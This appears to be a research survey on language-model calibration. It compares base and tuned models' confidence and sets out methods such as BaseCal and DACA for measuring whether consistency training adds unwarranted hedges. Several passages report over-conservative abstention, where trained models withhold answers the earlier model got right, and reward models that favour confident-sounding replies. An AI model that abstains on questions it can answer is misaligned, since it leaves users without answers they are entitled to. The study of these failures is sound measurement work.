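Base models became underconfident when they wrote out their reasoning on math problems. On grade-school problems, the most common final answer was almost always right, but it often had only a weak plurality because the chains of reasoning reached different answers. An answer that appears in only 50% of reasoned samples can therefore be nearly certain to be correct. An investigator who used this agreement to measure base confidence would miss many questions on which the base model effectively had the answer.

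Nakkiran and colleagues also tested their condition directly by training a small add-on for several Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from the question alone, how each model's answers would be distributed. Calibration was good in the same settings where the add-on predicted well. The test doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so an investigator could run it on forecasts or open research questions. But passing it would not be enough to show good calibration, because the theory also assumes that the questions resemble the pretraining data.

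### What post-training does to calibration

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the contrast between base and tuned models widely known. It plotted accuracy against confidence on part of MMLU, using the probabilities the model gave to the four answer letters. The base model's points lay close to the diagonal that marks perfect calibration, and post-training moved them well away from it. OpenAI did not disclose enough about the training for readers to identify which stage was responsible.

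Later studies compared the training stages in open models, with mixed results. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model on example instructions and found that calibration generally worsened with more passes over the data. Machine-generated examples worsened it more than examples written by volunteers, and RLHF afterwards did not worsen it significantly further. By contrast, Nakkiran and colleagues found that, in a family of models built on Mistral 7B, the version with only supervised fine-tuning was better calibrated than the one that had also undergone DPO.

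Supervised fine-tuning damaged calibration in the first study even though it also uses log loss. Log loss rewards calibration only on the training data, and He et al. point out that each demonstration contains one answer, treated as certain. A model trained repeatedly on a small set of demonstrations can lower its loss by becoming more confident about everything. The size and variety of the data, and the number of passes over it, may therefore matter as much as the training stage.

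In a narrow demonstration, He et al. also showed that a model can learn to answer on request in a new format without losing its calibration. They trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama model to judge whether pairs of questions were duplicates, then tested it on MMLU. When they computed the loss only on the opening parenthesis of replies such as "(A)", the model learned to begin its reply with a choice and stayed about as well calibrated as the base model given examples. When they computed the loss on the letter, the model became overconfident.

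Recent models show the same gap between base and tuned versions. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) measured ECE on MMLU for six pairs of models. They also tested the tuned models with the base models' plain prompt, to separate the effect of training from that of the chat format.

| Model | Base, plain prompt | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat format |
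|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Every tuned model was more accurate than its base model but worse calibrated. Most of the loss in calibration came from the training, and the chat format added about 0.03 on average. The loss ranged from 0.05 for the larger Llama model to 0.36 for the smaller Gemma model, so one model's figure is a poor guide to another's.

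### Why a tuned model's probabilities stop measuring belief

Part of this apparent overconfidence is a change in what the probabilities mean. Suppose that everything a model has learned supports "yes" with probability 0.8. In this narrow sense, 0.8 is its belief, or credence. A base model that predicts text well will say "yes" about 80% of the time. Now suppose that training rewards the model with 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it says "yes" with probability $s$, its expected reward is

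$$0.8s + 0.2(1-s) = 0.2 + 0.6s$$

The best choice is $s = 1$, which means the model always says "yes". A person who thinks "yes" is the more likely answer would do the same, rather than say "no" one time in five to be calibrated. The probability of saying "yes" is now the probability of an action, so on a calibration plot the model appears 100% confident and 80% accurate, though its credence may not have changed.

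RLHF usually includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which softens the effect. He and colleagues give the optimal result:

$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, $r$ is the reward, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the starting model assigns "yes" a probability of 0.8, and the expected rewards for "yes" and "no" are 0.8 and 0.2. With $\beta = 1$, the probability of "yes" rises to about 0.88. With $\beta = 0.1$, it rises to more than 0.999. The belief is the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from $\beta$, a training setting.

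Some of the original information may still be recoverable. Kadavath and colleagues found that an RLHF model looked badly miscalibrated, but that raising its sampling temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities without changing their order. With two options, a temperature of 2.5 turns 0.97 into 0.80. This suggests that training had exaggerated the differences between options without erasing them.

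But the best temperature varies by subject. When He and colleagues applied the same value to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, ECE fell from 0.31 to 0.08 on professional law but rose from 0.07 to 0.24 on jurisprudence. They did better by choosing the temperature for each task so that the chat model's probabilities matched those of its base model. Like the before-and-after comparison, this method uses the base model as a standard of confidence, and it works only where the base model is well calibrated.

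One can also ask the model to state its confidence. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that the probabilities ChatGPT and GPT-4 stated in words were better calibrated than their token probabilities. That is what one would expect if choosing an answer had become an action but information about the answer's reliability was still available. But when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked recent open models for a percentage for each of four options in turn, the results were poor. The tuned models' ECE in the chat format ranged from 0.41 to 0.71, and the base models' ECE ranged from 0.17 to 0.52. A base model's good calibration therefore applies to the probabilities it assigns and does not extend to statements such as "I am 60% sure".

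### Rewards that favor confident answers

The argument so far assumes a reward for being correct. In RLHF, the reward comes from a model of human preferences, which can favor confidence whether or not the reply is good. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested this by adding random confidence scores to pairs of replies that people had already ranked. In one test, a reward model called ArmoRM scored two copies of the same good reply, one with a confidence of 7 to 10 out of 10 and the other with 0 to 3. It gave the more confident copy a higher score in 2,884 cases and the less confident one a higher score in 89. When both copies were of the same bad reply, it still favored the more confident one, by 2,598 cases to 374.

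The preference for high confidence scores often outweighed quality. Without those scores, ArmoRM gave the better reply a higher reward in about 92% of pairs. When the better reply had a low confidence score and the worse one a high score, ArmoRM gave the worse reply the higher reward in 59% of pairs. A second model, trained with DPO, had a weaker bias and still usually rated the better reply higher with the same mismatch. Leng and colleagues tested numerical scores, so the results do not show that reward models penalize words such as "possibly" as much.

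Common benchmarks also reward guessing over abstaining. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that most of them give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a guess can only help the score. Developers who select models by these scores will tend to choose ones that seldom abstain.

What a base model's confidence measures affects the choice of reference model. Suppose a base model assigns an answer a probability of 0.6, the chat model built from it states the answer without hedging, and consistency training adds "possibly". The hedge is new relative to the chat model, but it restores some of the base model's uncertainty that post-training had hidden. So although the chat model is the closer reference, the base model may be the better guide to whether the change was warranted.

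### How far base confidence can be trusted

Even a perfectly calibrated base model can be wrong about the chance of error on a particular question. Suppose it assigns a confidence of 0.7 to each of its answers to 100 questions, half about European history and half about local sports. If it gets 45 of the history questions and 25 of the sports questions right, it is calibrated overall, since 70 of the 100 answers are correct. But its confidence is too low for history and too high for sports. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a model can be calibrated on several groups of questions at once if it can easily tell them apart, as with math and trivia. Their argument gives less reason to expect calibration on groups with no obvious marker, such as questions whose answer changed shortly before the training data ended.

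A separate problem is that the training text can be wrong. If 80% of the relevant text repeats a misconception, a model can minimize log loss by giving the misconception a probability of 0.8. OpenAI found that the GPT-4 base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, and that post-training produced a large improvement. Nakkiran and colleagues say that their theory does not guarantee calibration on such questions. Kadavath and colleagues did find good calibration on TruthfulQA when the prompt listed the possible answers, so the format matters even here. Still, if a model starts hedging about a popular myth after consistency training, that may be an improvement, even if the base model was confident.

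The evidence is also mostly limited to exams, trivia and math, which have short answers that researchers can mark. MMLU includes moral questions, but they are multiple choice with one answer marked correct, whereas open-ended dilemmas and requests for personal advice have no answer key. Log loss gives some reason to expect calibrated forecasts of future events, since texts written after an event often report how it turned out. But for a question such as whether to forgive a friend, there may be no fact for the base model's probability to match. If there isn't, a probability of 0.9 would show only which opinion is common in its training text.

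## Measuring the two models on the same question

To look for new hedges, an investigator chooses a reference model, then asks it and the consistency-trained model the same question, in a prompt format suited to each model. The investigator finds the reference model's preferred answer and its confidence in that answer, then classifies the trained model's reply as a committed answer or a hedge. A poor choice at any step can make the investigator miss a new hedge or report a false one.

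### Matching the prompts

Chat format marks the start of each conversation turn with special markers, which a base model may never have learned. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), a small base model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, wrote gibberish when prompted in chat format. A few-shot prompt, which gives several questions with their answers and then the new question with its answer left blank, suits a base model better. A tuned model normally gets the question in chat format. But if each model is prompted only in its usual format, a difference in hedging could come from the weights or from the prompt.

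Testing the tuned model with both the base model's few-shot prompt and the chat format separates the effect of the new weights from the effect of the format. *As a Language Model* (2026) uses this method to study how models refer to themselves. Suppose a base model hedges on 2% of questions, while the tuned model hedges on 5% with the same few-shot prompt and on 20% in chat format. The new weights then add 3 percentage points with the prompt held fixed, and switching to chat format adds another 15. Users see this extra hedging in chat, but consistency training may not have caused it, since the model could have learned to hedge in chats at an earlier stage. Testing the checkpoint saved just before consistency training, also in chat format, would show whether it had.

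Prompt format can change the size of a difference between models without reversing it. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) measured how strongly Qwen2.5 models favored the better of two options. Chat format greatly enlarged the margins for two of the tuned models, but the tuned model beat its base at every model size in both formats. *LLM DNA* (2025), which infers from models' outputs whether they are related, was 1 to 3 percentage points more accurate when tuned models received plain prompts like those given to the base models. Neither study measured hedging.

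The examples in a few-shot prompt also affect what a base model appears to know. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) measured how often base models solved a problem at least once in 20 attempts. Adding examples raised a three-billion-parameter Llama model's score on grade-school math from 57% to 74%, but lowered its score on medical calculations from 62% to 46%. An investigator who tries only one prompt could therefore conclude that a model lacks knowledge when the prompt caused the failure.

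Examples can suppress hedging too. If all five examples give a definite answer, the base model will tend to do the same even when it is mostly guessing, and an "I don't know" from the trained model will then be counted as hedging that appeared after training. One safeguard is to repeat the test with an example answered "I don't know", and to count the base model as committed only if it still names an answer.

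### Scoring an answer with the base model

Once the prompts match, the investigator needs the base model's confidence. One way to get it is to let the tuned model answer and ask how probable the base model finds that answer. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, published in January 2026, developed this method to correct overconfidence in tuned models without using correct answers. They gave both models the same five-example prompt, which asked for brief answers. If $x$ is the prompt and the tuned model's reply consists of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the confidence is

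$$c_{\text{base}}(x,y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} P_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The base model reads the reply one token at a time and assigns each token a probability given everything before it, without writing an answer of its own. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the table compares the ECE of the confidence based on these probabilities with the ECE of the tuned model's own average token probability. The last column gives results for temperature scaling, which uses correct answers to adjust the tuned model's confidence.

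| Question set | Tuned model's own confidence | Base model's confidence | Adjusted using correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Natural Questions | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| WebQuestions | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| SQuAD | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| MMLU | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The base model's score was well calibrated on TriviaQA and MMLU but not on the other three sets. On Natural Questions, confidence and accuracy still differed by 25 percentage points on average, so answers with a base confidence of 0.9 could be correct much less than 90% of the time. Qwen and Olmo models showed the same pattern. Their expected calibration error fell to 0.11 for Qwen and 0.03 for Olmo on TriviaQA, but only to 0.32 and 0.23 on Natural Questions.

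Tan and colleagues don't explain the difference, but averaging the token probabilities may contribute to it. Averaging keeps long answers from scoring low merely because they are long, but the result is not the probability of the whole answer. If the base model gives "18" a probability of 0.60 and then gives "83" a probability of 0.95, the average is 0.78, while the probability of writing "1883" is 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57. Names that are hard to guess but easy to finish once started would therefore get inflated scores.

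Scoring requires running a second model, so Tan and colleagues also tested a version that needs less compute. They trained a linear map from the tuned model's final internal state to the base model's, using up to 10,000 questions from each set without their correct answers. The base model's output layer then turns the mapped state into token probabilities. Averaged over three models and five question sets, ECE was 0.37 for the tuned models' own confidence, 0.16 for full scoring and 0.19 for the map. The success of such a simple map suggests that tuned models keep much of the information behind the base model's confidence. Nobody appears to have tested whether this is also true after consistency training.

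### Sampling the base model's own answers

The other way to measure base confidence is to sample the base model's own answers and group them by meaning, as Nakkiran and colleagues did. This supplies a reference answer as well as a confidence, whereas scoring gives only the base model's confidence in the tuned model's answer. If the tuned model's answer is "1883" and the base model would give "1883" in 30% of its replies and "1888" in 60%, scoring measures the base model's confidence in 1883, while sampling also shows that its most common answer is 1888.

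Sampling is the more natural choice for finding new hedges, because a hedge is new only if the reference model committed to an answer. But sampling takes more compute and is noisier. With 50 replies and a true share of 0.70, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50), or about 0.065, so estimates between 0.57 and 0.83 would be unsurprising. With 10 replies, the standard error is about 0.14. An investigator who samples only a few times will label some uncertain answers as confident. Grouping the replies also requires a judge, usually another language model, to decide which ones mean the same thing.

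### Why scoring fails on a hedged reply

BaseCal's formula works only if the reply contains an answer. Suppose the trained model is asked when Krakatoa erupted and its reply is "I don't know". If the base model gives "I" a probability of 0.01, "don't" 0.90 and "know" 0.97, the average is 0.63. That looks like moderate confidence, but it measures how predictable the phrase is once it has begun and gives no information about the eruption date.

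A qualified statement contains an answer, but most of its tokens concern something else. In "Sources differ on the year, though 1883 is often given", only "1883" answers the question. After five examples with one-word answers, the base model may give "Sources" a very low probability as the first word just because the style doesn't match. The resulting low score could make the hedge look justified even if the base model puts almost all its probability on one year. Tan and colleagues asked for brief answers and did not test their score on hedged replies.

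The remedy is to ignore the wording of the hedge and score a fixed set of candidate answers, all in the same short format. If $A$ is the set, the base model's share of support for an answer $a$ is

$$s(a) = \frac{P(a \mid x)}{\sum_{a' \in A} P(a' \mid x)}$$

Here $P(a \mid x)$ is the probability of the whole answer, found by multiplying its token probabilities. Suppose the base model gives "1883" a probability of 0.57, "1888" 0.02 and "1815" 0.01. The share of the total for "1883" is 0.57 / 0.60 = 0.95. If the consistency-trained model gives the same three answers 0.190, 0.007 and 0.003, the share is still 0.95, although the probability of "1883" has fallen by two-thirds. Tuned models' probabilities are often overconfident, so the second 0.95 is better evidence of which answer the model gives the highest probability than of how likely that answer is to be correct.

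The candidate answers can come from the base model's samples and from earlier checkpoints' replies that commit to an answer. Leaving out a plausible answer inflates every other answer's share, so the set should be broad, and it must be the same for both models. Yes-or-no forecasts have a ready-made set, but requests for advice usually don't, and two sensible replies may differ in too many ways to list.

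The candidate answers should also follow the question, because ranking freestanding statements could underestimate a capable base model's knowledge. In *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) turned nearly 89,000 multiple-choice questions into statements, one for each option, such as "Krakatoa erupted in 1883". They tested whether 95 models assigned the true statement the highest probability. Larger models were only slightly better at this, although they were much better at picking the right option when asked directly. In a smaller check, scoring the options after the question gave results similar to those of asking directly.

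The investigator must also label the hedge separately from the correctness of the answer. Tan and colleagues used a language model to grade replies as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Under their instructions, a reply is correct if it contains the right answer and no contradiction, even if it adds "I'm not sure". Most abstentions would be graded as not attempted, but the qualified reply about Krakatoa would probably get the same grade as an unhedged correct answer.

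### When the two models prefer different answers

A base model's confidence is harder to use when the two models prefer different answers. Suppose they disagree on 100 questions. The base model gets 35 right with an average confidence of 0.35, and the tuned model gets 55 right. The base model is calibrated, but its confidence applies to its own answers. Using 0.35 as the tuned model's confidence would understate that model's accuracy by 20 percentage points.

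Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, therefore drop such questions. Their method, disagreement-aware confidence alignment (DACA), looks for a temperature $\tau$ that brings the tuned model's probabilities as close as possible to the base model's. For each question, it minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\tau; x) = \mathbf{1}\{\hat{y}_{\text{base}} = \hat{y}_{\text{tuned}}\} \sum_i p_i(x) \log \frac{p_i(x)}{\sigma_i(g(x)/\tau)}$$

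The sum is the KL divergence between the base model's probabilities $p_i$ and the tuned model's adjusted probabilities. The softmax function $\sigma$ turns the tuned model's raw scores $g(x)$ into probabilities. The first factor is 1 when both models prefer the same option and 0 when they don't.

Without that factor, disagreements between the models can raise the temperature without limit. Suppose the tuned model gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 and the base model gives it 0.30. Raising the temperature lowers the 0.95 toward 0.50 but never below it, because temperature doesn't change which option is more likely. The closest it can get to 0.30 is therefore 0.50, which requires an infinite temperature. Trying to restore calibration on such questions would produce the same constant forecast that satisfies many consistency checks.

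With disagreements excluded, DACA cut the ECE of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct on MMLU from 23.7% to 8.6%, slightly below the 9.7% from temperature scaling on a small set of correct answers. For open-ended questions, Luo, Wang and colleagues asked each model whether a proposed answer was correct and used the probability of "yes" as its confidence. With this measure, DACA reduced the ECE of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on TruthfulQA from 31.0% to 5.2%. The yes-or-no question is also another way to turn a free-text answer into a fixed set of options, though it still doesn't work when a reply contains no answer.

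Disagreement between base and tuned models is too common to ignore. In *SupportCal*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (September 2026) found that the median disagreement rate across model pairs was 28.9% on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, and 46.7% on MathQA, a set of math word problems. Adding some of the disagreements back improved calibration, which was best when they included roughly 40% to 60% of them. Adding all of them at full weight made calibration worse again.

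SupportCal gives each disagreement a weight that depends on how close the base model came to choosing the tuned model's answer:

$$u = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(\hat{y}_{\text{tuned}})}{\max_k p_{\text{base}}(k)}$$

If the base model gives its own choice 0.45 and the tuned model's choice 0.40, $u$ is 0.89. If it gives them 0.90 and 0.05, $u$ is 0.06. A high $u$ can also mean that the base model is unsure and spreads its probability widely, so SupportCal multiplies $u$ by the average of the same ratio in several other base models. Questions where the two models agree keep a weight of 1. SupportCal reduced average ECE from DACA's 6.7% to 5.1% across 12 models on MedMCQA, and from 7.8% to 5.7% across seven models on MathQA. The other base models mattered in some cases, such as Qwen2.5-14B on MathQA, where using $u$ alone gave an ECE of 8.4%, worse than DACA's 6.1%.

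Both methods can discard or discount questions because they need only enough to estimate one temperature. A search for new hedges can't do that, because the discarded questions may contain the hedges. Suppose the base model gives 1888 a probability of 0.60 and 1883 a probability of 0.35, the chat model says "1883", and the consistency-trained model says "possibly 1883". The base model's confidence in 1883 is only 0.35, so "possibly" looks reasonable. Recording a base confidence of 0.60 would instead suggest that training had weakened a fairly firm belief. The comparison should therefore record the base model's probability for both answers and report cases where the models' answers differ as a separate group.

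Intermediate layers may help explain why a base model and its tuned version give different answers. In *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) converted the internal state at each layer into probabilities for the answer options. When the two models agreed on the final answer, their probabilities stayed close through most layers, and the tuned model was more confident at the end. When they disagreed, their probabilities separated sharply at an intermediate layer.

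The Dual-Align method chooses one temperature to reduce two mismatches between the models. The first is in their final probabilities, and the second is in how evenly each model's support for its answer is spread over the layers after the split. The second mismatch gets more weight on questions where the split is sharper. On MMLU, Dual-Align lowered the ECE of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 10.8% to 2.9%. DACA gave 7.8%, matching only the final probabilities gave 10.3%, and matching only the spread over layers gave 6.1%. The same comparison of layers might show whether a new hedge appears only near the output or follows an earlier change in the preferred answer, but the study did not examine hedges.

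### What a reference model must get right

All these methods assume that the base model is a good standard. The theorem in *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) requires the reference model to be calibrated, but not to be more accurate than the model it corrects. Under this condition, an improvement is guaranteed exactly when the two models' forecasts cannot both be calibrated.

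In their example, one model gives an investment a 10% chance of doubling in half of all cases and a 70% chance in the other half, an average of 40%. The reference model always gives 50%. If the reference is calibrated, the investment doubles half the time, so the first model's forecasts are too low on average. The smallest correction raises them to 20% and 80%, which lowers the Brier score by 0.01 for any true rates in the two halves that average 50%. But if the true average is 40%, the reference is wrong, and the same correction raises the Brier score by 0.01.

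Kong and colleagues also give a bound for an imperfect reference. The improvement is at least $A - B\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $A$ measures how far the correction moves the forecasts, $B$ reflects how strongly the loss responds to that move, and $\varepsilon$ is the reference's calibration error. Because of the square root, even a small error can noticeably lower the bound. For example, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 subtracts $0.1B$. They suggest checking the reference on a small set of questions with known answers. For forecasts, these could be similar questions that have already resolved.

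A calibrated reference model is little help in finding hedges if it gives few confident answers, like the one in the example that always says 50%. The Llama-3.1-8B base model was a milder case in the experiments. Its ECE on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, was only 0.02, the lowest of three base models. Using it as the reference cut the tuned version's ECE from 0.25 to 0.13, but DACA cut it to 0.05. Kong and colleagues attribute the smaller improvement to the Llama base model's many low-confidence answers.

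### Choosing a checkpoint

The best reference depends on what the investigator wants to learn, and the three main candidates answer different questions.

| Reference model | What a new hedge shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | The model once preferred an answer to which it no longer commits | Any stage of post-training could be responsible |
| Instruction-tuned checkpoint | The hedge appeared after instruction tuning | Later stages may come before consistency training, and confidence may be inflated |
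| Checkpoint just before consistency training | The hedge appeared during the consistency run | Confidence may be inflated, and some hedges may already be present |

The checkpoint just before consistency training is the best comparison for deciding whether a hedge is new. It can take exactly the same chat prompts as the trained model, so differences in format don't affect the comparison. Showing that the consistency objective caused the hedge, rather than the data or format of the run, still requires a control run.

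The confidence of the checkpoint just before consistency training may be a poor guide to whether a hedge was warranted. Luo, Wang and colleagues tested versions of Llama-3.1-8B on MedMCQA and found an expected calibration error of 14.9% after supervised fine-tuning, 25.1% after DPO and 25.2% after reinforcement learning. But fine-tuning doesn't always harm calibration. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) compared models before and after supervised fine-tuning in 216 combinations of dataset, model and confidence measure, and found that calibration worsened in 112 and improved in 104. So it makes sense to check the calibration of both models, then use the checkpoint to identify new hedges and the base model's confidence to judge whether they were warranted.

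The label "base" also needs checking, because developers often add instruction data or worked reasoning late in pretraining. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traced the word "wait", which reasoning models write before reconsidering a step. In the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3, it appeared about 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after the first stage of pretraining, 4.03 times after mid-training and 4.94 times in the released base model. Reinforcement learning alone rarely introduced the word, which stayed below 0.05 per 1,000 tokens in 17 of 18 models that started from bases without it. Cautious phrases could enter a base model in the same way, although "wait" is not itself a hedge. If they do, a comparison with the released base will miss hedging that began in mid-training.

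Going back to an earlier checkpoint avoids some of this influence but may give a much less capable model. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Olmo 3 scored 0.1% after the first stage and 35.7% after mid-training. The earlier checkpoint would rarely solve such problems, so comparing against it would rarely reveal a correct answer that was lost in later training. It may still be a usable reference for simple facts, such as the date of an eruption.

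### When outsiders cannot get the base model

Developers of closed models seldom release the base versions, and some open models also come without one. Kou and colleagues list Qwen3.8-27B as one such open model. The full version of BaseCal needs the base model's probabilities for a given text, and the lower-compute version needs the base model's output layer. SupportCal also needs the tuned model's own base.

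DACA can use a base model from another family. Luo, Wang and colleagues calibrated GPT-4o, whose base OpenAI has not released, with three small open base models. ECE on MedMCQA fell from 21.2% to 8.0% with Llama-3-8B, 7.8% with Qwen2.5-7B and 7.0% with Gemma-3-12B. This worked because DACA uses the substitute only to help set one temperature for the whole question set. A substitute can't show how confident GPT-4o's base model was on any particular question. If Gemma gives an answer high probability and GPT-4o hedges, GPT-4o's base may have given that answer low probability.

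If the developer of a closed model offers an earlier version, an outsider who can obtain only text can sample it and group its answers by meaning. This shows whether hedging increased between the two releases, but not which stage of training was responsible. The earlier release will also usually be a chat model that has already learned when to hedge. The full comparison therefore depends on the developer, who has the checkpoints and can run them on the same questions.

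## Counting new hedges against what the earlier model knew

Once both models have answered the same questions, an investigator can count the new hedges and check how many are on questions the earlier model would have got wrong. The count is only as accurate as the method for recognizing hedges, and every available method makes mistakes.

### Finding the hedges

The simplest way to detect hedges is to search for phrases from a list. *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) treated a reply as "I don't know" if it contained wording such as "I'm not able to" or "I'm not familiar with". A list like this misses "Sources differ on the year", but a longer list that included "may" could flag ordinary answers that mention the month. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) left "none" off its list of abstentions because it can be the correct answer.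 Some replies admit ignorance but also give the right answer. Yang and colleagues counted these as correct when measuring accuracy but as abstentions when measuring caution.

A language model can instead judge the whole reply. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) used one in *DECLINECRAFT* to label answers to questions about Minecraft, some of which concerned items added after the models' training data ended. When they asked how many armor points copper horse armor provides, one model replied that no such item existed and that it would therefore provide none. They labeled such replies "premise denials" rather than abstentions because, however careful they sound, they make a factual claim that the model had no way to check. The judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 96% of 70 labels. Most disagreements concerned replies that abstained in one sentence and denied the premise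 in the next. Counting premise denials as abstentions would have changed some of the study's conclusions, so it is safer to decide how to count them before looking at the results.

Human coders also make mistakes, even when they agree. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), Sadi, Tasin and colleagues had two people rate how much uncertainty each reply expressed. Their agreement was 0.498 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it rose to 1 after they reread the definitions and rated the replies again. But both raters had been marking requests for clarification as wrong answers, and a later audit relabeled 247 replies as abstentions.

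Even a small detector error rate matters because new hedges may be rare. Suppose neither model hedges on any of 1,000 questions, but the detector wrongly flags 2% of replies. It will report about 20 new hedges (0.98 × 0.02 × 1,000) and about 20 that disappeared, so counting changes in both directions exposes the problem. Random sampling can also produce apparent new hedges when the hedging rate hasn't changed. If a model hedges in 10% of its replies to a question both before and after training, comparing one reply from each version will show a new hedge 9% of the time. Sampling several replies from each version gives a better estimate of whether the rate changed.

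### What unprompted hedges reveal

An investigator also needs to know how informative hedges are in models without consistency training. Sadi and colleagues gave five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each in a clear version and in a version with a key reference removed, such as "Of which tribe was this chief?" They did not ask the models to express uncertainty. The models hedged in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their correct ones.

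Sadi and colleagues summarized this with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer is more hedged than a randomly chosen correct one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 means hedging is no guide to errors, and 1 means it separates wrong answers from correct ones perfectly. If replies are classed only as hedged or unhedged, the value is 0.5 plus half the difference between the hedging rates for wrong and correct answers, or 0.5 + (0.247 − 0.111)/2 = 0.57. With three levels of uncertainty, they got 0.56. If hedges are this uninformative in ordinary models, a consistency-trained model's hedges could track errors poorly even if consistency training didn't make them worse, so the earlier model's hedges need the same test.

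A model might still use each phrase consistently by its own standards. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models on 11 question sets. They told each model to use at most one hedging phrase per sentence when uncertain, then measured its confidence in a sentence as the share of further samples that did not contradict it. The confidence for a phrase such as "I think" is the average over the sentences that contain it. A second language model identified the phrases. In a manual check of 300 samples, it missed none, and 97% of the phrases it identified were hedges.

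The averages carried over only partly to new questions. Within one question set, they missed the model's actual confidence by 0.08 to 0.16 on average, depending on the model. When the averages came from a different set, the error was 0.12 to 0.29. Different phrases also tended to go with similar levels of confidence. For most models, the phrases ranked in a similar order across sets, partly because unhedged sentences usually ranked highest. When Liu and Cohan left those out, the average rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. It is therefore unsafe to translate "possibly" into a fixed probability, or to assume it means the same in medical and trivia questions.

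Consistency training can also make their measure of confidence misleading. If a model replies "Sources differ" every time, no sample contradicts any other, and its measured confidence is 1. A new hedge should therefore be judged against the earlier model's confidence.

### The nine-cell table

Yang and colleagues compare a model before and after training by placing each question in one of nine cells, based on whether each version answers correctly, answers wrongly or abstains.

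| | Earlier model correct | Earlier model wrong | Earlier model abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later model correct | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Later model wrong | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Later model abstains | 7 | 8 | 9 |

New abstentions are in cells 7 and 8, while cell 9 holds questions on which the model already abstained. If $N_k$ is the number of questions in cell $k$, their two main scores are

$$S_{\text{prudence}} = \frac{N_8 + N_9}{N_5 + N_6 + N_8 + N_9}, \qquad S_{\text{over-conservativeness}} = \frac{N_7}{N_1 + N_4 + N_7}$$

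Prudence is the later model's abstention rate on questions the earlier model did not get right, excluding any that the later model now answers correctly. Over-conservativeness is its abstention rate on questions the earlier model got right. The honesty score is the average of prudence and one minus over-conservativeness. A model that never abstains has an honesty score of 50%, because its prudence and over-conservativeness are both 0. A model that abstains at random also scores about 50%, because its prudence and over-conservativeness are about equal.

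The scores cover only abstentions. To include hedged answers such as "possibly 1883", an investigator can record hedging and correctness separately, so that this reply counts as both hedged and correct.

Yang and colleagues used the scores to compare ways of training a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model to admit ignorance. They sampled ten replies to each of 8,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA. The "absolute" method trained the model to abstain if all ten replies were wrong and to give a correct answer otherwise. The "confidence-verb" method also put a statement of confidence before each answer. The "multisample" method kept the correct replies, replaced each wrong one with "I don't know", and trained on all ten. If the model was right seven times out of ten, its training data for that question contained seven answers and three abstentions. The table shows the results on other TriviaQA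 questions, in percent.

| Method | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Honesty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 0 | 0 | 50.0 | 73.7 |
| Prompt permitting "I don't know" | 33.8 | 12.5 | 60.6 | 64.7 |
| Absolute | 47.7 | 9.9 | 68.9 | 71.3 |
| Confidence-verb | 58.9 | 10.7 | 74.1 | 73.3 |
| Multisample | 67.7 | 15.9 | 75.9 | 68.9 |

Multisample had the highest honesty score but also the highest over-conservativeness. Of every 1,000 questions, the original model got 737 right and 263 wrong. Multisample abstained on 15.9% of the 737, or 117, and on at most 67.7% of the 263, or 178. So at most 60% of its new abstentions fell on questions the original model had wrong, compared with 26% if it had abstained at random. Its abstentions were clearly concentrated on the original model's errors, but at least two in five withheld an answer that the original model had right.

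### Splitting the table by base confidence

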